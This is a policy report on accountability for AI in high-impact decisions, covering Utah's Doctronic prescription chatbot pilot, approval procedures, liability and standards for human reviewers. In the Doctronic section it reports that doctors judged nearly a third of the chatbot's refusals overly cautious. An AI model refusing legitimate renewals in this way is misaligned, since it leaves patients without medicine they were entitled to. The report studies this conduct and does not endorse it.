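The rules on research with human subjects mostly do not apply to companies. The main US regulation, known as the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A lender that uses its own money to find out whether its own tool works meets neither condition, so no ethics board has to approve the trial and no applicant has to consent. In the best-known example, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users in 2012 to study their emotions.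 Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, concluded that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself. People in medical trials are better protected because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own consent rules for studies of the products it regulates.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make a healthcare decision under a sandbox agreement. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

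*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes Doctronic's prescription chatbot. A patient pays $4 and picks from about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

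The state's permission is narrow as written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits it to 12 months and lets either the state or the company end it at any time for any reason. Before the chatbot discusses a prescription renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. Doctronic must also send the state monthly figures on renewals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with the AI. It must report any harm it learns of, and patients keep their right to sue.

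Physicians' checks are meant to loosen in phases. In the first phase, a doctor reviews each of the first 250 renewal requests in each group of medicines before it goes to the pharmacy, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%.

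Accounts of phase two differ. The pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems describes a retrospective check of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample. If no errors were found, an error rate of 0.3% would still be possible after the full review, and 3% after a sample of 100.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when the system was deliberately attacked. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

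In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic also reports a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare explains as the share that either a first or a second doctor found appropriate. The 91% is more informative, because the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had not accepted and so could only raise the agreement rate. Both figures come from the company's own doctors, who judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered.

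The AI did not renew the prescription in the other 28% of cases. Doctors considered 31% of those decisions, or nearly 9% of all requests, overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. It probably should, but the tuned version would need new checks, because doctors' agreement with the more cautious version would not show how safe the tuned one is.

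Later figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic reports that journalists obtained data showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The data don't show whether the rest went to doctors, failed or were abandoned by the patient. The state has since started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals they examined, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If they examined only renewals the AI had completed, the rate is above 2%. These cases are a reason to keep a doctor's check, though they don't show that any patient was harmed. During phase one, a doctor was supposed to catch such cases before the prescription went out.

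The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact, and it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch. The two sides have since formed a working group. Whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission is unsettled, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought it.

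The most practical dispute is over what patient information the AI can access. Some of the medicines need regular blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing records, and compares the trial with the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for an average case, but less reassuring for a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last visit.

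Utah is nevertheless expanding the programme. In October it announced pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy, along with outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). On 24 November the state published a draft law that would allow AI to act before a clinician's review only under a sandbox agreement, and would bar such agreements from waiving malpractice liability. Checking a sample, or checking after the output has reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that standard, phases two and three of the Doctronic trial have no meaningful review, which is presumably why the draft confines such systems to the sandbox.

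### Should live trials be easier?

The best argument for easier trials is that some facts emerge only in live use, not from closed files, such as whether patients take their medicine more regularly when a renewal takes a minute, or whether underwriters ignore good advice. The existing process also does harm, though no experiment records it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions. Those are the company's figures, and automated renewal would prevent only some of those deaths, but even a small share would be many people. A supervised trial also produces reports and has an end date, while a company that simply launches its product does not have to offer either. *Utah's Experiment With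 AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, treats the pilot as a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

But the people in a trial bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to the company and later customers. Medical research addresses this through consent and independent ethics review, and a commercial pilot may have neither. The company running the pilot usually wants to expand, and it often collects the data used to decide whether it can. The trial can then become the first stage of the launch, with nobody well placed to conclude that it failed.

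These objections deserve more weight when people cannot avoid the trial. A patient in Utah can ignore Doctronic and see a doctor as before. Loan applicants cannot opt out if the lender assigns them to the AI group without telling them, and neither can most patients covered by Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI in prior authorization. It seems reasonable to make permission easier to get for trials that people choose to join, provided that someone outside the company grades the results and the regulator sets in advance the error rate at which the trial must stop. Trials that people cannot avoid should meet a higher standard.

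A lender can also design a live trial so that the tool never causes a refusal. Staff decide every application without the AI, and the tool then picks out some of the refused applicants for a second look. If the lender approves some of those people and tracks their repayments, it also gets evidence about applicants it used to turn away, which closed files can't supply. The remaining danger is that some of them won't be able to repay, so the lender should keep the loans small and check that each one is affordable.

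## Who should approve a high-impact use, and on what evidence?

A senior manager should give written approval for each high-impact use of AI, after somebody who neither built nor bought the tool has reviewed it. The manager needs the power to switch the tool off, and should not be judged mainly on how many cases the tool clears. Of the six regimes compared below, only the one for US federal agencies requires a named person to sign for each use, and that person need not be senior.

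### The procedure

1. **Register the use.** Staff record the tool, its version, its supplier and the decision it will affect. One product with two uses needs two entries.
2. **Rate its impact.** Somebody outside the team that wants the tool decides whether its output could count against an applicant, customer or patient.
3. **Get an independent review.** The reviewer reads the test results and writes down any objections.
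4. **Accept the remaining risk.** A named senior manager reads the objections and signs, or declines to.
5. **Set conditions.** These cover who may use the tool, for what, and which results will stop it.
6. **Monitor.** The owner checks live results against the conditions.
7. **Approve again** after a material change, or when the approval expires.

The second step matters most, because a use rated as low-impact skips all the later ones.

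### Federal agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, requires most of these steps in M-25-21, the April 2025 memo that exempts small pilots. The memo rates AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's access to housing, insurance or credit. It presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including those for federal loans, access to public housing and the allocation of care under public insurance. Human oversight does not by itself change the rating. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must give written reasons to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule them.

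The memo's impact assessment compares the expected benefit with the existing process, and covers data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. A reviewer who took no part in development then comments on the assessment, and the agency must pass those comments to the person who signs to accept the risk. This is the memo's best feature, because the signer cannot later claim to have been unaware of the objections.

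OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, preferably those who answer for the programme's results. But only the Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement, and the officer cannot delegate that decision. The officer must find in writing that complying would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, recertify the waiver every year, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

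A programme manager can therefore approve a tool that has passed every step, but only a more senior official can waive a step. The argument for letting programme managers approve tools is that they understand the work, but they often also have a backlog that the tool would clear. A private company doesn't answer to OMB and publishes no waivers, so it has more reason to require a senior signature.

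### Banks

American banks have approved models formally for longer than most organisations. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It made the board and senior management responsible for controlling model risk, and called for "effective challenge" from people independent enough to criticise a model and influential enough to change it.

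On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still expects banks to validate most models before first use. It recommends clear accountability but does not specify who should approve a model. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on legal violations and unsafe practices. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

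The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a machine-learning model that scores a loan application, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends a refusal. Each bank must work out suitable controls for excluded tools under its own risk management.

A second gap is that the agencies now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general. Wrongly refusing 100 good borrowers may cost a large bank very little, so a model that does this could count as low-risk. A bank that wants to protect applicants needs a separate rating for harm to them.

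The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework ties controls to the consequences of failure and how much freedom the tool has, rather than to its sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

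According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" name accountable executives, require approval at important stages, and reassess a use after a material change, but none of this is mandatory. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. A bank without an approval file breaks no specific rule, but it should expect an examiner to ask for something like one.

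### Insurers, hospitals and the EU

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and roughly half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin says commissioners expect insurers, under existing insurance law, to have a written AI programme run by senior managers who answer to the board, with testing, checks on suppliers and records that a regulator can inspect. It also says insurers should match their controls to the risk to consumers, which makes it a better guide than the bank guidance for decisions about individuals. It does not require an executive to sign off on each use.

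The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends a formal governance structure with clinical, technical and compliance expertise, regular reports to the board, and monitoring after launch. A hospital should also check that a tool works on its own patients, who may differ from those in the supplier's data.

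Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority. The Act does not require a senior person to sign the assessment or a second person to check it. Like the other duties for Annex III systems, this one starts on 2 December 2027.

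| Regime | Status | Who approves each use? | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | A named official, not necessarily senior | Required |
| Bank model guidance, 2026 | Recommended, mainly for large banks | Not specified | Recommended |
| OCC examiner framework | Suggestions for examiners | Left to the bank; may include named executives | Scaled to the risk |
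| NAIC bulletin | Regulators' expectation in adopting states | Left to the insurer; senior managers run the programme | Expected, through validation and audit |
| Joint Commission | Voluntary | Left to the hospital | Recommended |
| EU impact assessment | Binding from December 2027 | Not specified | Not required |

### How much evidence is enough?

An approver should first decide how many serious errors would be tolerable, then ask for a test large enough to rule out more. Suppose a landlord receives 4,800 applications a year. A serious error might be ranking an applicant on another person's criminal record. If the approver would accept at most 24 such errors a year, the error rate must be no higher than 0.5%.

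By the rule of three, the landlord needs 600 carefully checked cases with no serious error. If the test turns up one error, it needs about 950 cases to support the same conclusion, and with two errors about 1,260. (For one and two errors, the 95% upper limits are roughly 4.7/*n* and 6.3/*n*.)

The right ceiling depends on how many such errors the landlord's staff make now. A tool that makes at most 24 a year is an improvement if staff make 40, but not if they make five. Few organisations know this figure, so someone should check staff decisions on the same cases as part of the test.

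### A one-page approval file

The file below is for a landlord that wants to rank rental applications. The names and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Ranking tool, version 4.2. Approval expires after 12 months |
| Purpose | Put complete applications in order for staff to read, by the estimated chance of falling two months behind on rent in the first year |
| Excluded uses | Automatic refusals; setting rents or deposits; renewals; evictions; any use of social media posts |
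| Accuracy | Among 800 past tenants, 9% of those ranked in the top half fell two months behind, against 16% in the bottom half |
| Serious errors | 2 in 1,500 applications tested in shadow mode. The true rate could be 0.42%, or about 20 a year |
| Results by group | Ranked in the top half: 52% of 700 white applicants, 48% of 500 Black applicants, 49% of 300 others. An earlier version gave 55%, 42% and 52% |
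| Reviewer capacity | Two trained staff with 120 hours a month between them. At 15 minutes each, they can review 480 applications; the landlord expects 400 |
| Notice | "We use software to help rank rental applications. A member of staff reviews every application before we decide. To find out what information the software used, correct it or ask for another review, contact us at this address." |
| Independent review | Priya Shah, compliance. Objection: the test included few applicants with no credit history. Response: staff will read those applications without a ranking |
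| Stop conditions | A refusal that nobody reviewed; an untested new version; five serious errors in three months; a gap above 10 points between the two largest groups over three months; more than 480 applications in a month |
| Owner | Dana Ruiz, head of leasing, who can switch the tool off |
| Risk accepted by | Martin Cole, chief operating officer, with signature and date |

The results by group show why the approver needs more than a pass mark. In this example, the supplier narrowed the gap between white and Black applicants from 13 points to four by dropping credit scores for people whose housing vouchers pay most of the rent. With groups of this size, the remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about 10 points, or be slightly reversed. Cole accepts that uncertainty, so the file has a stop condition for it. Whether a particular gap is lawful is a separate question of discrimination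 law.

The landlord measures the gap over three months because a single month's 400 applications are too few to measure it reliably. Chance alone could move a monthly figure by 11 points in either direction, and staff would soon learn to ignore the false alarms.

When organisations gather evidence for an approval, they are most likely to leave out reviewer capacity. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said this after staff reductions. If an approval assumes two reviewers and one of them leaves, the owner should put fewer applications through the tool or switch it off, even though the software hasn't changed.

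A landlord with four units has no compliance department, but can still fill in most of this page and ask someone outside the business to read it. If the supplier won't provide the test results, the landlord should read the applications without AI.

### When the supplier changes the model

The Colorado General Assembly defines a "material update" as a new version, patch or other revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use, or to change that use. Changes to model parameters, default settings and documentation can qualify. Routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes do not qualify unless they materially influence the results.

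A material update is a good trigger for re-approval, but Colorado does not require re-approval after one. From 1 January 2027, the developer must tell deployers about a material update "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update has gone live. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer that they exist. The deployer has no duty to test the new version, but it must keep records for three years. A refused applicant can ask for the version number, if there is one, so a landlord needs to know which version ranked which applicant.

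Colorado has also removed an incentive to do more. The 2024 act let companies defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2026 act dropped this protection, according to the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

The harder case is a screening company's ranking tool built on another company's language model. If that other company replaces its model, the rankings may change even though the screening company has not changed its own software. The screening company would probably have to notify its customers once it knew, or should have known, that the change mattered. The language model's developer may have no obligations to those customers if it never marketed or configured the model for such decisions.

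A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Those versions are obsolete, but customers still often buy services that change under the same name.

A deployer can reduce the problem by asking for a contract that provides a fixed version, advance notice of any replacement, and a period in which both versions are available. It should also keep a set of closed applications, say 1,000, and run them through the old and new versions. Comparing totals is not enough, because both versions will put 500 applicants in the top half even if 30 have moved up and 30 down. Somebody should read those 60 files and check whether the people who moved down have something in common. Language models can also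 give different answers to the same question, so the deployer should first run the old version twice. If 20 applicants switch halves between those two runs, the new version accounts for only some of the 60.

Some changes that call for a new review don't come from the supplier. OMB's term "significant modification" includes changes in the context, scope or purpose of a use that make earlier evaluations misleading. A landlord who starts using the tool for retirement housing has made such a change, because a ranking tested on working tenants may be wrong for people who live on pensions. The approver should also review the use again after new instructions to a language model, a new data source or a different cut-off.

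An urgent security fix can't always wait. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may occasionally need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on that use or closer monitoring. The landlord could install the fix and have staff read applications unranked until the comparison is done.

### Does approval work?

Nobody appears to have compared wrongful refusals at organisations with and without an approval procedure. Most of the evidence is about whether organisations follow the procedure, and it is not encouraging.

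In April 2025, OMB gave large federal agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, said the agency still needed a board and also had to classify its high-impact uses better.

How an agency classifies an AI use can decide whether stricter requirements apply. OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes advice from the federal personnel office that tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the stricter category. That may be a fair reading where staff do most of the evaluation. But outsiders can then learn little from a low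 number of waivers, because an agency needs no waiver for a use it has rated as low-impact.

New York City's law on hiring software has the same weakness in the private sector. Employers must publish a bias audit if their software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, but they decide for themselves whether it does. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Some of the others presumably used no such software, but an outsider cannot tell which. After the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, the state comptroller re-examined them and found at least 17 potential violations.

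Surveys suggest that policies are more common than tests. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. In an NAIC survey of health insurers published in May 2025, 92% reported AI governance principles modelled on the NAIC's. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and an insurer with such principles may never have refused a tool because of them.

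Critics complain that approval committees delay useful tools and that they approve everything. Both can be true of the same committee. If it meets for two hours a month and has 40 proposals to consider, each gets three minutes, and any that miss the meeting wait another month. Rating the proposals by impact first would help with both problems. If only four are high-impact, each can have half an hour, and the other 36 can go ahead under ordinary rules. OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

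Delaying a tool that would correct existing errors lets those errors continue, so reviewers also need a deadline. If they miss it, the proposal should go to a more senior manager, because treating silence as approval would reward the committee for doing nothing.

Rubber-stamping is harder to detect, because a committee that approves all 50 of its proposals may have improved many of them first, or staff may have dropped their worst ideas, expecting questions. The committee should therefore record how many proposals it changed, how many their sponsors withdrew and how many approved tools it later had to stop. An organisation could also test the committee by submitting a proposal with a serious flaw, such as a ranking tool with no results by group, and seeing whether anyone objects.

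## Who is accountable, and what must a human reviewer be able to do?

In most cases, the organisation that uses an AI system is legally accountable for the decision, regardless of who built the system or reviewed the case. The executive who approved its use and the employee who reviews each case answer mainly to their employer. The reviewer can fairly be blamed for a bad decision only if they had the time, information and authority to overrule the system, and protection for doing so.

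### Four roles

Each party in the invented approval file can be at fault for something different. A supplier built the ranking tool, a landlord uses it, chief operating officer Martin Cole accepted the risk, and two trained staff read the applications.

The supplier, as developer, is responsible for how the tool works and what it told its customers. If it hides a known limitation, Colorado's attorney general can act against it from 1 January 2027, and the landlord may be able to sue for breach of contract. Applicants have a more direct claim against a company that sells reports about them, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them sue if the company did not follow reasonable procedures to keep those reports accurate.

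The landlord, as deployer, is accountable for the decision itself, both to applicants in court and to regulators. The Colorado General Assembly provided that using the software does not excuse or justify a breach of any other law, so the landlord cannot blame the software. The landlord is also accountable for its staff. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that a company is ordinarily liable under the Fair Housing Act for discrimination by its employees, but that its officers and owners are not liable merely because they control it.

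Cole would therefore not automatically owe a refused tenant anything. He answers to the board if he approved the tool on weak evidence or ignored the independent reviewer's objection. Some executives also answer personally to a regulator. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed IT migration because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. An executive who approves a lending model bought from a supplier is in a similar position.

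The reviewer is accountable for how carefully they review a case, normally to their employer, who can discipline or dismiss them. A court can hold employees liable for their own discrimination, but applicants usually bring claims against the company, which has more money. Doctors and nurses also answer to a licensing board, which can suspend their licence without the employer's agreement, but many underwriters and leasing staff have no such board.

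### Who pays

In discrimination suits under state law, Colorado's act divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, and the tool's output materially influenced the decision.

Suppose a court awards refused tenants $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault and the landlord 30%. The act itself does not make the two companies jointly liable. Unless another law lets the tenants collect the full sum from either company, they will get only the landlord's $30,000 if the developer is bankrupt.

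A contract clause is void if it makes the developer or the deployer pay for the other's discriminatory acts. There is an exception for developers that met their documentation duties and whose customer used the tool for a purpose the developer never intended. Both companies can still buy insurance. The law firm Ogletree reports that the attorney general's office has asked for comments on a harder case, in which an outside vendor operates the tool for the deployer.

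These rules cover discrimination claims. If a landlord ignores a request for human review, the tenant can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the act. If the attorney general thinks the landlord can fix the violation, the landlord gets 60 days to do so before any enforcement action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The grace period provision expires in 2030. Kara Williams, a lawyer for the privacy group EPIC, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

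The act exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the health privacy law, from certain sections, but the section on fault is not one of them. A hospital that faces a discrimination claim over a decision influenced by AI may therefore share fault with its supplier.

EU law gives some victims a better chance of full compensation. Under GDPR, a person harmed by unlawful data processing can claim the whole loss from any organisation responsible for it, leaving that organisation to recover the others' shares. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so developers can be liable even if they were not at fault for injuries caused by defects in products they put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by faulty dosing software could claim under the directive, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan could not, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial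 loss. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### Three standards for the reviewer

Colorado, Anthropic and the EU all describe what a reviewer needs, though they require the review at different stages.

| | Colorado: "meaningful human review" | Anthropic: "qualified person" | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | After an adverse outcome, on request | Before the decision takes effect | Throughout use |
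| Authority | Approve, modify or override the decision | Change the recommendation | Disregard, override or reverse the output; stop the system |
| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | Not specified | Not specified |
| Competence | Training to conduct the review | Training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | Necessary competence and training |
| Knowledge of the tool | Intended use, material limitations, categories of input, principal factors | Not specified | Capacities, limitations and how to interpret the output |
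| Deference to the tool | Must not default to the output | Must review "meaningfully" | Must be able to stay alert to automation bias |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though deployers owe "necessary support" |
| Protection from reprisals | Not in the act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Anthropic, which can limit or end access | National authorities, from December 2027 |

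Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence is the most demanding item in the table. For a tenant like Mikhail Arroyo, the reviewer would have to look at the court record as well as the words "Record(s) Found". The requirement not to default to the output is harder to check, because an employer has to look at a reviewer's decisions over many cases.

The act also requires the reviewer to understand the principal factors behind the output, so the developer usually has to supply them. Developers must provide instructions for meaningful human review where it applies, but they can withhold trade secrets. If a developer withholds even the principal factors, its customers' reviewers cannot meet the standard.

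Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people who are able to oversee it. National authorities can fine either company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Neither article makes the individual overseer liable.

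Of the three standards, only Anthropic's policy places responsibility on the reviewer, who "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. But the policy binds Anthropic's customers, and an employee who reviews loans is normally not the customer. A refused borrower probably could not sue the reviewer based on that sentence, though an employer could cite it at a disciplinary hearing.

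### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Under Colorado's act, a deployer must provide human review and reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define.

The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) listed factors for deciding whether human review is reasonable, including how serious and reversible the harm is, how much the primary evidence would help, the deployer's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The deployer would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

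One of these factors, the availability of qualified reviewers, could reward a deployer for understaffing, because a lender that trains only one reviewer can then argue that they are scarce. A better test would be whether a lender of that size could reasonably have trained more.

The August draft also added that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Managers must not steer the result, the reviewer must be protected from retaliation, and automated decision-making technology may not be used to assist the review. The deployer would have 45 days to respond and, where possible, would suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime.

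Two examples in the draft show how much reviews can vary. In the first, a property manager refuses to renew a lease because of recorded violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The tool lacks that information, so running it again would not help, and the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. In the second, a shop refuses to give a customer its credit card. The reviewer need only confirm that the tool worked and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. That fits poorly with the act, which requires reviewers to consider relevant primary evidence. If the score wrongly includes somebody else's debt, checking the tool will not reveal the error.

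The department revised these rules in October, and the final version may differ again. Crenshaw objects that the October draft is still more prescriptive than the act, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output, which are two of its more important elements. His objection is stronger on protection from retaliation, which the act does not mention. Still, a reviewer who expects to lose their job for overriding the tool has no real authority, so the department's reading seems reasonable.

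According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses covered by California's rules on automated decision-making technology must generally let people opt out of it or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

### When a score is the decision

All three standards assume that the reviewer works for the organisation making the decision. In credit, it can be unclear which organisation that is. A lender whose loan officer signs every refusal might also think that Article 22 of GDPR does not apply, because it restricts solely automated decisions.

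The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit bureau Schufa. The applicant asked Schufa to disclose the data it held and delete entries the applicant said were wrong. Schufa disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

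The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, so the score already had a significant effect on the applicant. The judges also objected that, under Schufa's argument, Article 22 would not apply to the bureau because it did not grant loans, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

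A bureau in this position needs one of the exceptions to Article 22. If it relies on a contract or on explicit consent, it must also let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Having a loan officer at the bank does not solve the problem if the officer nearly always follows the score. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", but a lender can check how many low-scoring applicants it approves. If it approves 2 in 100, the score probably determines the outcome, whereas a lender that approves 40 in 100 has a good argument that its staff decide.

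Three later changes matter to lenders:

- The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision.
- The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax Article 22. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that have become law, and a lender should follow the existing article unless it can confirm that Parliament and the Council have adopted the change.
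- The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The UK act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone should not be enough to exempt a decision from the safeguards.

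### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises the main objection to relying on a human reviewer, which is that the blame falls on a person who had little control. She compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

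A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how this can happen. An Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been streaming a television show, so there was some basis for blaming her. But she had no control over Uber's decisions to disable the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

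A lender could do the same thing less visibly by giving an underwriter 200 recommended refusals a day, telling the regulator that a human reviews every one, and dismissing the underwriter when the errors become known.

The company generally still pays the damages when a reviewer is held personally responsible, but this does not protect an underwriter's job, reputation or licence. A more persuasive argument for personal responsibility is that it gives reviewers some power. A doctor who could lose their licence for signing a refusal they hadn't read has a strong argument against a manager who wants faster work. This helps less in leasing offices, where the manager can find somebody else to sign.

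Defenders of human review also point out that an applicant may otherwise have nobody to talk to. This is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it doesn't justify having one who can't change anything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies require, and that an agency should have to show that its oversight works before relying on it. That makes the people who choose the tool and set the workload responsible for showing that review works, which seems right. A reviewer should be accountable for ignoring a document in the file, but if the schedule left no time to open it, the executive responsible for the schedule should be accountable.

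### Can this person say no?

An organisation can check each reviewer's position with four questions, preferably by asking the reviewers themselves without their manager present.

| Does the reviewer have... | Evidence of it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time? | Enough hours for the expected number of cases, including difficult ones | Refusals signed seconds apart, as some insurers' physicians have done |
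| Information? | Access to the original documents and the main factors behind the output | A screen that shows only a score or a colour |
| Authority? | Power to change the result without asking anyone | Overriding the tool needs a manager's consent, but agreeing with it does not |
| Protection? | Past overrides that cost the company money and did not harm the reviewer's pay or prospects | Targets for agreeing with the tool |

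If any answer is no, the organisation should not count the arrangement as human review. Answering yes to all four does not guarantee good decisions, because reviewers in experiments sometimes missed a tool's errors even when they were free to correct them.

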